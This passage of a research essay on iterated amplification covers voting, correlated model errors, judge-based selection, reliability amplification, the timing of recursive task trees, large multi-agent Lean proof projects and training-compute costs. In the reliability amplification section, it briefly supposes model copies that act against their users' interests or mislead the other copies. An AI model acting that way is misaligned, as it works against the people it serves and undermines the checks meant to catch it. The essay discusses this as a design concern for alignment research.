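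The best model for the job is the one with the lowest cost per correct vote, which in these tests favored small models over reasoning models. Meyerson and colleagues add that reasoning models with higher prices per token than the ones they tested would have cost more than GPT-4.1-mini even with no mistakes.

Some mistakes weren't random. One step took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason, while two wrong answers competed with the right one. The first two votes on a step were also both wrong more often than chance would predict. Throwing out long or badly formatted responses made these double errors less common, since responses tended to run long when the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Accuracy fell from about 99.9% to around 90% once a response passed 700 tokens.

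The experiment tested only whether models could carry out a known strategy. A coordinator in iterated amplification has to find the strategy, and voting on the pieces can't repair a bad split. A preliminary test on multiplication came closer to this task. Some calls to the model proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, other calls voted on the proposals, and the process repeated down to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system solved 100% of problems multiplying two five-digit numbers and 95% of those multiplying two six-digit numbers.

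### Mistakes that every copy makes

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on a shorter puzzle and ran into trouble. In Checkers Jumping, two groups of pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping. With 12 pieces on each side it takes 168 moves. They also put the winning strategy in the prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle this often:

| Method | 11 pieces per side | 12 pieces per side |
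|---|---|---|
| One call per step | 14% | 0% |
| One call per step, with voting | 76% | 16% |
| Voting plus looking ahead | 100% | 56% |

On most steps, o4-mini almost never made a mistake, but on a few hard ones it was wrong more than half the time. Adding votes on those steps made the wrong answer more likely to win, and one wrong step is enough to ruin the whole solution.

The last row shows a partial remedy. When the votes on a step disagree, the model plays out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and the one before it. A bad move may then lead to a contradiction that the model detects. This uses extra computation only on disputed steps. It can't catch a mistake if all the first votes agree on it, because the system then moves on without looking ahead.

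Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different steps, so mixing models might help. Within one model, though, repeated answers can be worth much less than their number suggests. If the errors of any two answers have correlation ρ, then n answers are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies this formula to competition mathematics. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 votes, and no number of attempts can count as more than 3.3. Telling each attempt to use a different strategy seemed like a natural fix, but it didn't work.

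The correlation can be much higher. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906 across questions, so 30 answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if the answers had scattered evenly around the truth.

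The answers to any one question varied independently, but around the wrong number. Three rounds of debate brought them 93% closer together but no closer to the truth. Mixing five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with teams of a single model, but no mixture beat its best member. These models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and stronger ones may be wrong about fewer things. A transit forecast also needs estimates of this kind.

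Similar results come from quite different tasks:

- In planning workflows, *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) reports that when a wrong plan from Qwen3.5-9B won a vote, the same plan won again in a separate run in 24 of 25 cases. For GPT-4o-mini, a different way of generating plans usually produced a different winner, so changing the procedure can help some models.
- In predicting how people would vote, *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) found that Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Five runs were no more accurate than one for the groups it predicted worst.
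- On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84%, while the best single model scored 91%.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calibrated a model of committees on 28 language models and found that some error remains however many voters are added.

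Even a small rate of errors that voting can't remove can matter a great deal over several rounds. Suppose voting removes every random mistake, but in each round the new model is consistently wrong about 1% of questions, however many votes are taken. With ten subquestions per node, the upper bound on the final error rate is 11% after two rounds. After three rounds it exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the error rate.

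Distillation may make the problem worse. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites evidence that voting helps less as repeated self-training improves a model's single answers. A model that has learned the team's usual answer will probably give that answer more consistently, whether or not it's right.

### Judging answers instead of counting them

A judge can sometimes pick out a right answer that most attempts missed. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-5.4 nano attempted 500 software repairs eight times each. Other calls to the model assessed each repair, discarded those with no support, and compared the rest in pairs. The system submitted the repair that won the most comparisons. The researchers ran similar tests with other models on mathematics and formal proofs.

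| Task | One attempt | Majority vote | After judging | At least one attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | 67.0% | – | 76.4% | 79.0% |
| Competition mathematics | 48.8% | 58.6% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| Altered grade-school mathematics | 49.1% | 66.9% | 75.5% | 83.6% |
| Hard formal proofs (five attempts) | 19.5% | – | 25.0% | 32.3% |

Judging beat majority voting by 9 to 13 points in mathematics. The gain on software repairs is slightly smaller than it looks, because the 67.0% baseline comes from a separate run and the eight attempts averaged 68.4%. The result for proofs could be due to chance.

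In 89% of the software tasks that the system still failed, none of the eight attempts was a correct repair, so better judging couldn't have solved them. Doubling the attempts to 16 raised the share of tasks with at least one correct repair by only 0.2 percentage points.

More judging didn't help much either. With one vote per pair, the system solved 75.5% of tasks at $0.97 each. With three votes it solved 76.2% at $1.10, and with 15 votes it solved 75.9% at $1.85. The formula predicts that accuracy will keep rising with more votes, but it assumes the votes are independent, and the judge probably repeated its mistakes.

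Better information was more useful. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues let another model read the surrounding code before comparing repairs, its comparisons were right 59% of the time instead of 54%, and the system solved 69.6% of tasks instead of 67.0%. A poor judge can also make results worse, as on a task that required sentences containing certain words, where judging lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%.

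The share of tokens spent on judging depends on how long the attempts are. Judging used 2.8% of the tokens in the software experiment, where each attempt involved a lot of reading, but 98% in mathematics, where the solutions were short. Almost all of these tests involved one choice at the end of a task, so they support the claim that a judge can find good answers but provide little evidence about whether the method works over a million steps.

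### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Christiano pointed out that combining many calls to a model makes a system more capable but less reliable, and that repeating this over several rounds could push the chance of failure close to one. He proposed a complementary step called reliability amplification. Three copies of the model discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and all three vote on which proposals to approve. The system then picks at random among the proposals with the most approval.

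If each copy goes wrong with a small probability ε, two go wrong together with probability roughly ε². The scheme therefore mainly has to handle cases where one copy is bad and two are good. It works if the good copies can recognize good proposals at better than chance. Christiano was especially worried about copies that act against their user's interests, but the arithmetic is the same for honest mistakes.

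Suppose a team consists of 11 calls, each with an error probability of ε. The team then errs with a probability of at most 11ε. If the system runs the whole team three times and takes the majority answer, it errs only when at least two runs do, and the probability of that is at most 3 × (11ε)², or 363ε². This is smaller than ε whenever ε is below about 0.28%. Starting from 0.1%, errors fall to 0.04% after one round and 0.005% after two. Starting from 1%, they could rise to 3.6% and then 48%. A developer could therefore stop errors from growing by tripling the computation used to produce answers, provided that the model is already very reliable, its mistakes are independent and distillation adds no new ones.

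Christiano explained why this is harder than ordinary error correction in computers:

- There may be many good answers. If a copy chooses at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and the good copies can't agree with each other, voting can't push the error rate below 1%.
- A long plan may depend on ideas that only one copy has worked out. The others can't take over if that copy later fails, unless the group first agrees on a shared version of the plan.
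- The copies need to be about equally capable. A bad copy that is much smarter than the others could mislead them.
- Discussion uses up time that the copies could have spent on the question.

Because of that last drawback, reliability amplification makes the system somewhat less capable. The two kinds of amplification must produce a net gain when combined, which Christiano thought plausible but far from certain. He also noted that reinforcement learning tolerates some errors. If the team misjudges 1% of the answers it scores, the average reward changes by only about 0.01, so very bad behavior should still score poorly.

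His argument assumes that failures are rare on every question. If the model nearly always fails on some questions, voting makes it fail on them even more reliably, as happened on the hard steps in Checkers Jumping.

### Which tasks have small, checkable steps

Voting works best when a step is small, has one right answer that different calls will write the same way, and is easy enough that the right answer is the most common one. Arithmetic, looking up a figure and applying a fixed rule usually meet these conditions.

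An independent check is better still. Aksu shows that when an answer passes a check, its odds of being right are multiplied by the share of right answers the check passes divided by the share of wrong answers it passes. Say a model is right 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If a check passes 90% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones, the odds for an answer that passes rise tenfold to 15 to 1, or 94%. A second check of the same quality would raise this to 99.3%, but only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first check and the model. Another copy of the same model would rarely meet that condition.

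A perfect check makes voting unnecessary. On the million-step task, a model that is right 60% of the time would need an average of 1.7 attempts per step instead of 230 votes. If the model always gets a step wrong, the check reveals the failure, so the developer can leave that question out of training instead of teaching the next model a mistake.

Mathematical proofs come closest to this ideal, since a program can check each line of a formal proof. Software has tests and type checks, although faulty code can pass them. Plans that follow known rules are also easy to check. In one of Sunkaraneni and colleagues' experiments, a model planned how to restack blocks, and its first plan worked 59.5% of the time. Choosing among five plans raised success to 99.0%, whether a team of model judges or a simple plan checker chose. The version with judges used 114 million tokens. Generating all five plans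 and running the checker used 18 million, and stopping at the first valid plan would have used 6 million.

Scientific results can be checked by repeating the experiment, but that may take months. Many other questions can't be checked at all. In the transit example, a program can add up construction costs and compare ridership counts with their source. Several calls can extract the same figure from a report and settle disagreements by vote. But a forecast of ridership in twenty years can't be compared with a known answer, and copies of one model are likely to err in the same direction. The coordinator's choice of subquestions is even harder to check. If it leaves out the riverbank, the verdict can be wrong even when every reply is correct.

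## How long the process takes

A team of model copies can finish one training answer in minutes, even if the copies work one after another. A full run takes far longer because the developer has to produce many answers, check them, train on them and repeat the process with the new model. Extra hardware speeds up most of that work, but some steps can't start until others finish.

### The critical path through a tree

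Suppose each call produces a 1,000-token reply at ten tokens per second, so it takes 100 seconds. If the subquestions at each node don't depend on one another, they can run in parallel, and the time for a tree grows only with its depth. Twelve levels of subquestions take 20 minutes, plus 100 seconds for the original question. If each subquestion needs the answer to the one before, only one call can run at a time, and the time grows with the number of nodes. With ten subquestions per node, the same twelve levels would take 3.5 million years.

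Most questions fall somewhere in between. The solubility question, for example, takes two stages, one for the method of measurement and one for salt and sugar together. If every node works through g stages in order, the critical path contains

1 + g + g² + … + g^D calls

This is the formula for the number of nodes with g in place of b. With ten subquestions per node and 100 seconds per call, it gives:

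| Levels run | All subquestions together | Two stages per node | One subquestion at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 2 | 5 minutes | 12 minutes | 3 hours |
| 3 | 7 minutes | 25 minutes | 31 hours |
| 12 | 22 minutes | 9.5 days | 3.5 million years |

A third stage would raise the 9.5 days to two and a half years. The times in the first column also depend on an unrealistic amount of hardware, because the bottom level of the twelve-level tree runs a trillion calls at once. A developer who could run only a million calls at a time would need three and a half years to complete the tree, even if no subquestion depended on another.

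Iterated amplification avoids these times because it runs only the first few levels. With one level per round, each target takes at most 18 minutes, so the waiting over twelve rounds totals less than four hours. If each call wrote 20,000 tokens at the same speed, the total would be about three days.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the copies can run one after another instead of in parallel, so tasks that are hard to divide don't pose the problem they would for a group of people who all want to work at the same time. While one question waits for a reply, the chips can work on thousands of others. With a large stock of questions, the speed of a round therefore depends mainly on how many calls the hardware can run at once.

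Error correction can be made faster by using more computation. In the earlier calculation for a twelve-level tree, with votes that are right 90% of the time, each step needed either 103 votes or an average of 19 if voting stopped early. The 103 votes can run in parallel and finish in 100 seconds. The 19 votes take about half an hour if the system waits for each one before deciding whether to request another.

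### Rounds in sequence

When each round starts only after the previous one has finished, the time for a whole run is

elapsed time = R × (producing targets + checking them + training on them)

If, for example, each round takes six days to produce answers, two to check them and four to train the model, twelve rounds take 144 days. Doubling the hardware that produces answers would save three days per round, or 36 days in all.

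A developer could also run two levels per round and need only six rounds, but this would save time only with a lot of spare chips. With ten subquestions per node, each target would take 111 calls instead of 11. On the same hardware, producing the targets would take about 60 days per round, and the whole run about 400 days. With ten times as much hardware for production, the run would take 72 days.

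Training updates must also run in sequence, because each starts from the weights the last one produced. The 2018 runs took between 100,000 and 200,000 updates. At ten seconds each, 200,000 updates would take 23 days. Larger batches can reduce the number of updates, but they waste computation beyond the critical batch size.

Some kinds of checking take a fixed amount of time, however fast the hardware is. If each round required waiting three months for experimental results, twelve rounds would take at least three years.

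### Overlapping the work

The simplest way to save time is to start checking and training on the first answers while the team is still producing the rest. If each stage has its own machines, the slowest stage determines how long a round takes. In the example, a round would take a little over six days instead of twelve, and the run would take about 75 days.

This saving comes from running more machines at once, as with the second worker in 2018. Overlapping the three jobs would save no time if one set of chips did them all and was already busy around the clock.

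A developer can save more time by starting the next round before training has finished, but the new answers then come from an outdated model. If that model has learned only half of what it was supposed to learn in the last round, it gives the coordinator more wrong replies, and some of them end up in the next training targets. Even the correct answers may be worse than those the finished model would have helped to produce.

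Christiano and colleagues ran the coordinator, trained its imitator, produced answers and trained the model, X, all at the same time.

Overlap removed the pauses between rounds, but X still had to learn the levels in order. In the rearrangement puzzle, the team was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level down, because the team needed several correct replies from X to get one answer right. X then lagged slightly behind the team it was imitating.

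The team used a running average of X's weights, so one bad update had little effect on its next answers. Early experiments suggested that averaging made training more stable, and it didn't noticeably slow learning. The average covered 1,000 batches, at most 1% of a run, so the team was never far behind X.

Reinforcement learning systems also allow some delay. Gandhi and colleagues let training use attempts up to three batches old, so that one slow attempt doesn't hold up the rest. Each batch contained eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. Answers in iterated amplification could probably be older, for the same reason that they may be easier to reuse.

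### How much time recursion saves

Gandhi and colleagues also measured how delegation affects how long a single task takes. Their method, Recursive Agent Optimization, uses reinforcement learning with rewards from the task itself or from a model judge. The trained agent still launches helpers instead of learning to answer in one call, so the method isn't strictly amplification.

They compared it with a single agent on three kinds of task. The first is a crafting game, in which an agent makes an item from ingredients that it may have to make first. The second is long-document questions about transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, each at least 55,000 tokens long. The third is web research questions that take a series of searches to answer. The steps and times below cover only tasks on which both agents succeeded, or at least scored above zero.

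| Task | Success, single | Success, recursive | Steps, single | Steps, recursive | Seconds, single | Seconds, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy crafting | 97% | 100% | 11 | 21 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Medium crafting | 87% | 98% | 60 | 109 | 38.1 | 20.9 |
| Hard crafting | 20% | 88% | 252 | 694 | 180.0 | 73.3 |
| Long documents (average score) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 7.1 | 61.5 | 12.6 | 175.4 |
| Web research | 24% | 40% | 5.2 | 121.2 | 13.3 | 233.0 |

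On hard crafting tasks, the recursive agent took 2.8 times as many steps as the single agent but finished 2.5 times faster. It completed more than nine steps per second, compared with 1.4 for the single agent. Different ingredients can usually be made at the same time, and 83.9% of all delegations in the crafting game ran in parallel.

In web research, each search depended on what the last one had found, so only 1.6% of delegations ran in parallel and the recursive agent was 18 times slower. Its accuracy was 40% instead of 24%, but the test had only 50 questions, so the difference was 20 correct answers instead of 12.

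The recursive agent was 14 times slower on long documents, this time because it divided the transcript among helpers that together read all of it. The single agent had trained with a limit of 32,000 tokens, too few to read a whole transcript, so it had learned to search the text with short programs that were fast but often wrong. Nearly all the recursive agent's successful attempts used just one level of helpers, so a deep tree didn't cause the slowdown.

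The time saved on hard crafting tasks may not carry over to a training run. The single agent solved only a fifth of those tasks, so the comparison leaves out most of them. Gandhi and colleagues also gave each task its own eight high-end chips. In a large training run, each question would share chips with others, so 2.8 times as many steps would probably mean fewer finished answers per day.

Independent attempts are the easiest work to run in parallel, but they were a poor substitute for delegation. With 25 attempts at each hard crafting task, the single agent succeeded at least once on only 48% of the tasks. The recursive agent solved 88% with about half as many steps. A hard task may need a long chain of results that build on one another, and making more independent attempts doesn't extend the chain in any of them.

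A transit plan probably has both patterns. Separate helpers can estimate the construction costs of the two designs at the same time, but a revenue forecast has to wait for the ridership forecast.

### Large teams of agents

Several projects in 2026 used teams of agents on problems far harder than these. They show how long a large amplified effort can take without distillation.

Anthropic had dozens of agents running its Claude models rewrite Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. This took 11 days and about six billion output tokens. The result has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

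Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. The project succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. DAPLab, a Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform, explains that this lets agents and people work on different pieces in parallel (DAPLab, 2026). Agents can see which unproved statements are ready to work on.

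The agents in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* were poor at predicting how long their work would take. According to its timeline, their shared plan on the morning of the fifth day allowed one to three weeks to finish one major theorem, but they finished it that evening. Before anyone tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, which caught several false statements before the agents spent much time on them.

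In November, a team of 1,000 agents produced the proof again in 28.7 hours. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the team used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. But the second team used a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved, so the ninefold reduction in time can't be attributed to the size of the team.

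Adding agents seems to have brought diminishing returns. The second team had more than ten times as many agents as the first but wrote only about three times as many tokens per hour. Some of the agents' time must have gone into waiting, reading or running Lean. When Martin and his colleagues tried running about 100 agents on one shared machine, it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power so often that they had to stop or restart more than half the runs. For the team of 1,000, they gave each agent its own virtual machine, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes.

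OpenAI used an even larger team on an unsolved problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents proved that it can. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

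Part of that work had to happen in sequence. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved agents over from other problems. Agents added on the first day couldn't have used the solution, because it hadn't been found yet.

OpenAI was also still training the model while the agents worked, and moved them to a newer version partway through. This resembles overlapping rounds, except that OpenAI doesn't report training the newer version on the agents' results.

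Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's engineers and mathematicians, wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days. On a much smaller scale, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize a theorem about sums of three primes in three days.

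### What the teams cost

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, which allows a rough estimate of the cost of both Fermat projects. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens the OpenAI project used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The project used about 130 billion of those tokens on Navier–Stokes.

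| Project | Agents | Elapsed time | Output tokens | Cost of output at public prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, first version | Dozens | 11 days | 6 billion | $240,000 |
| Fermat, second version | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | 2 billion | $80,000 |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | 130 billion | $6.5 million |

These figures leave out the text the agents read. At $8 per million input tokens, the Fermat projects would cost twice as much if the agents read five times as much as they wrote. The companies' own costs may also differ from their public prices, especially for models they haven't released. Still, the last figure fits the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI executives gave reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

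Cursor, which makes software for writing code with AI, had teams of agents rebuild the database program SQLite within a fixed time. Some teams used one model for everything, while others used a frontier model to plan and a cheaper, faster one to do the work. The quality was similar, but the costs were very different. Better organization saved time. With the same model, a new version of the system passed 80% of the tests in four hours, while Cursor had to pause the old version within two hours because it had gone so far off course.

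A developer can also pay for speed. Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. Using it for every call would double the bill, but only the calls on the critical path affect the finishing time. If those made up a tenth of the total, speeding them up would add only 10% to the cost. The coordinator would have to identify them in advance, which is difficult if its time estimates are as far off as those in the Fermat project.

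### From one project to a round of training

If producing the answers for each round took as long as the first Fermat project, twelve rounds would take 132 days, not counting training. They would take about two weeks at the second project's pace. But a round needs many answers, and each project aimed to produce only one.

The intermediate results could also serve as training targets. The first Fermat project used about 200,000 output tokens for each theorem in the final proof, or about $8 at the Fable 5.2 price. It produced about 2,700 theorems a day. At that rate, one team would need about a year to produce a million targets, while 100 teams working on different problems could do it in less than four days. Each million targets would cost about $8 million.

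That calculation depends on having enough problems to work on and a computer that can check the answers. Checking was quick in these projects because Lean could do it. An equally large team working on transit plans might produce answers just as fast but take much longer to find out which ones to trust.

Waiting for people could add more time. A team of 100 people would take seven and a half working days to produce the 24,000 human examples, estimated earlier at three working years of labor, but the developer would need people throughout the run to keep the examples up to date. If training stopped for three days in each of twelve rounds while they worked, the run would take 36 days longer. The arrangement used in 2018 avoids those pauses because the imitator keeps producing answers while people supply new examples. The first Fermat project needed even less human time. The only mathematics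 people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, and they only occasionally suggested what to do next.

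## What the standard route to a frontier model costs

Training one of the strongest models of 2026 takes around 10²⁶ FLOP, though developers disclose little and guesses about similar models can differ by a factor of four. A growing part of that computation goes into generating text for the model to learn from. Amplification would also use a lot of computation to generate text, so in this respect the two routes differ only in degree.

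### Computation per model

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many of them took much less and that outsiders tend to overestimate the company's training runs. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account, reports both statements. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification from McCandlish that the total includes reinforcement learning.

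"Most" allows exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes from prices and hardware, guesses that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably took less, and that Opus 5 possibly did. If he's right, the statement doesn't cover Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released.

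Figures for other developers come mostly from outsiders:

| Model | FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (pretraining only) | about 8 × 10²⁴ | Calculated from a competitor's comparison |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | Developer's statement |
| Grok 3 | over 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 × 10²⁶ | Nesov's working figure |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate |
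| Claude Mythos 5, possibly GPT-5.5 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Nesov's earlier guess |

The DeepSeek figure relies on Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Magic, a startup that trains coding models, reports matching DeepSeek's model with about a fiftieth of the computation, which is half of what GPT-3 took. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so DeepSeek's model would have taken about 8 × 10²⁴.

Nesov's guess for Mythos 5 comes from *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, which he wrote before Anthropic's statement. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 belong to the same class of model, but his two figures differ by a factor of four. He also guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models, and now considers a quarter of that plausible. Some of the confusion arises because estimates don't always count the same kind of operation, and chips can perform 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones.

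In Epoch AI's data, Grok 3 (February 2025) was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the trend implies about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The number could be lower if outsiders have overestimated the size of Anthropic's training runs. More computation hasn't guaranteed a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

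A round figure of 10²⁶ is therefore a reasonable baseline for late 2026, with a plausible range from a few times 10²⁵ to 10²⁷.

### The final run and everything around it

Magic prices two of its runs at about $0.5 million and $4 million. At those rates, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost between $250 million and $320 million. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Larger companies pay different prices, but at Magic's rates one run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about 3% of what Anthropic spent that quarter.

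Much of the rest presumably goes into serving customers. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments and synthetic data. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer, says a company wants to be sure its algorithms are right before it commits to a long pretraining run.

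A company of Anthropic's size could afford to double the computation in a final run, but it might spend far more on the experiments needed to make an unfamiliar method work. Cost comparisons are difficult because the developers of the standard route have already paid for their experiments.

### How long a run takes

Nesov's revised guess is that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 models with the equivalent of about 25,000 H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 25,000 of them would take 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 would take 29 days.

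DeepSeek has published exact figures for an older and much smaller model, V3. Pretraining took 54 days on 2,048 chips, or 2.66 million chip-hours. Turning V3 into the reasoning model R1-Zero took another 198 hours of reinforcement learning on 512 chips. A fair guess is therefore one to four months for pretraining, plus days to months for reinforcement learning.

Extra chips shorten reinforcement learning less reliably than pretraining, because each update is supposed to use fresh attempts from the latest model. R1-Zero's math scores improved over about 8,000 updates. If each task took an hour and each update could start only after the previous one finished, 8,000 updates would take eleven months. Developers avoid most of this wait by training on slightly outdated attempts, as Gandhi and colleagues did with their recursive agents. But the standard route's critical path gets longer as models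 take on longer tasks, as it would in amplification.

It can also be hard to tell where one run ends and the next begins. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic each keep pretraining the same model between releases, and that Fable 5.2 is probably Fable 5 with more training. Developers also sometimes delay a run on purpose. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

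### What reinforcement learning spends its computation on

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters makes eight attempts at a question and writes 20,000 tokens each time. A program or another model scores the attempts.

- Generating the eight rollouts takes 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.
- Training on them takes 9.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The total is about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a quarter of it for generation, and it yields very little feedback. If each attempt either passes or fails, its score carries at most one bit, so the model gets at most eight bits. The same computation would be enough to pretrain the model on about 210,000 tokens, each of which corrects a prediction. The few bits from reinforcement learning can still be more useful, because they indicate whether the model did what the developer wanted.

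Many rollouts provide no feedback at all. When all eight fail or all eight succeed, none scores above the group's average, so the model learns nothing. A model that solves a question 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two times in three. The developer can skip the training step for such a group, but only after paying to generate it. Generation then takes a larger share of the total:

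| Questions that give useful feedback | Generation per useful question (FLOP) | Training per useful question (FLOP) | Share for generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.6 × 10¹⁶ | 25% |
| Half | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ | 9.6 × 10¹⁶ | 40% |
| A quarter | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 9.6 × 10¹⁶ | 57% |
| A tenth | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 9.6 × 10¹⁶ | 77% |

Generation takes an even larger share of the time, around 80% of training time in some systems according to Tian and colleagues. If those rollouts made up only a quarter of the operations, the chips ran at about a twelfth of the speed they reached in the rest of training. Some of this slowdown comes from writing one token at a time, and a batch may also have to wait for its slowest attempt or for an outside program. Amplified calls would be slowed in the same way, so a FLOP count understates the time they need, as it does for any method that generates a lot of text.

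In amplification, a coordinator and three helpers, each writing 20,000 tokens, generate half as much text as the eight rollouts. A team with ten subquestions generates about 40% more than the rollouts. If the developer trains only on the small team's 1,000-token verdict, the question takes 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in all, about an eighth as much as reinforcement learning. If the team also runs each call 19 times to remove random errors by voting, the question takes 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than twice as much as reinforcement learning.

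These sums leave out how much the model learns from each question, which could easily matter more. They do show that amplification isn't unusual in making many calls to the model for each training question. It could need an unusual amount of computation if it repeats those calls to correct errors or runs several levels of the tree at once.

### How the split has moved

Pretraining took 90 to 99% of training computation when European lawmakers were drafting the AI Act, according to Epoch AI. That share was probably not much different for OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. Epoch AI guesses that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% as much computation as pretraining GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. o1 scored 77% on the GPQA Diamond science benchmark, up from 48% for GPT-4o, partly because o1 also reasons for longer before it answers.

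*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which o1 is 0.51 units above GPT-4o. The frontier was advancing by about 0.55 units a year, so reasoning training and longer answers together gave nearly a year's progress for a small fraction of the original training computation.

Epoch AI estimates that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used a fifth as much computation as pretraining its base model. DeepSeek's own figures imply a smaller share, with about 101,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning, or 4% of the 2.66 million used for pretraining. The share measured in FLOP was probably even lower, because chips work less efficiently during generation. During this training, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%.

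After such results, developers quickly increased the computation they used for reinforcement learning. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that computation for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pretraining. At those rates, reinforcement learning would go from using a tenth as much computation as pretraining to using the same amount in about five months. xAI's launch slides for Grok 4, in July 2025, showed roughly equal amounts for the two.

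That growth couldn't last, because another year of it would have made reinforcement learning use about 200 times as much computation as pretraining. McCandlish's clarification also sets an upper limit on reinforcement learning, because if a Claude model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, its reinforcement learning did too.

For 2026, there are clues but no published split. One comes from comparing the models' abilities with their pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reproduces the figures that Kaplan gave, with abilities on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of many benchmarks:

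| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so loss is comparable only between models from the same company. OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no improvement in pretraining. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning.

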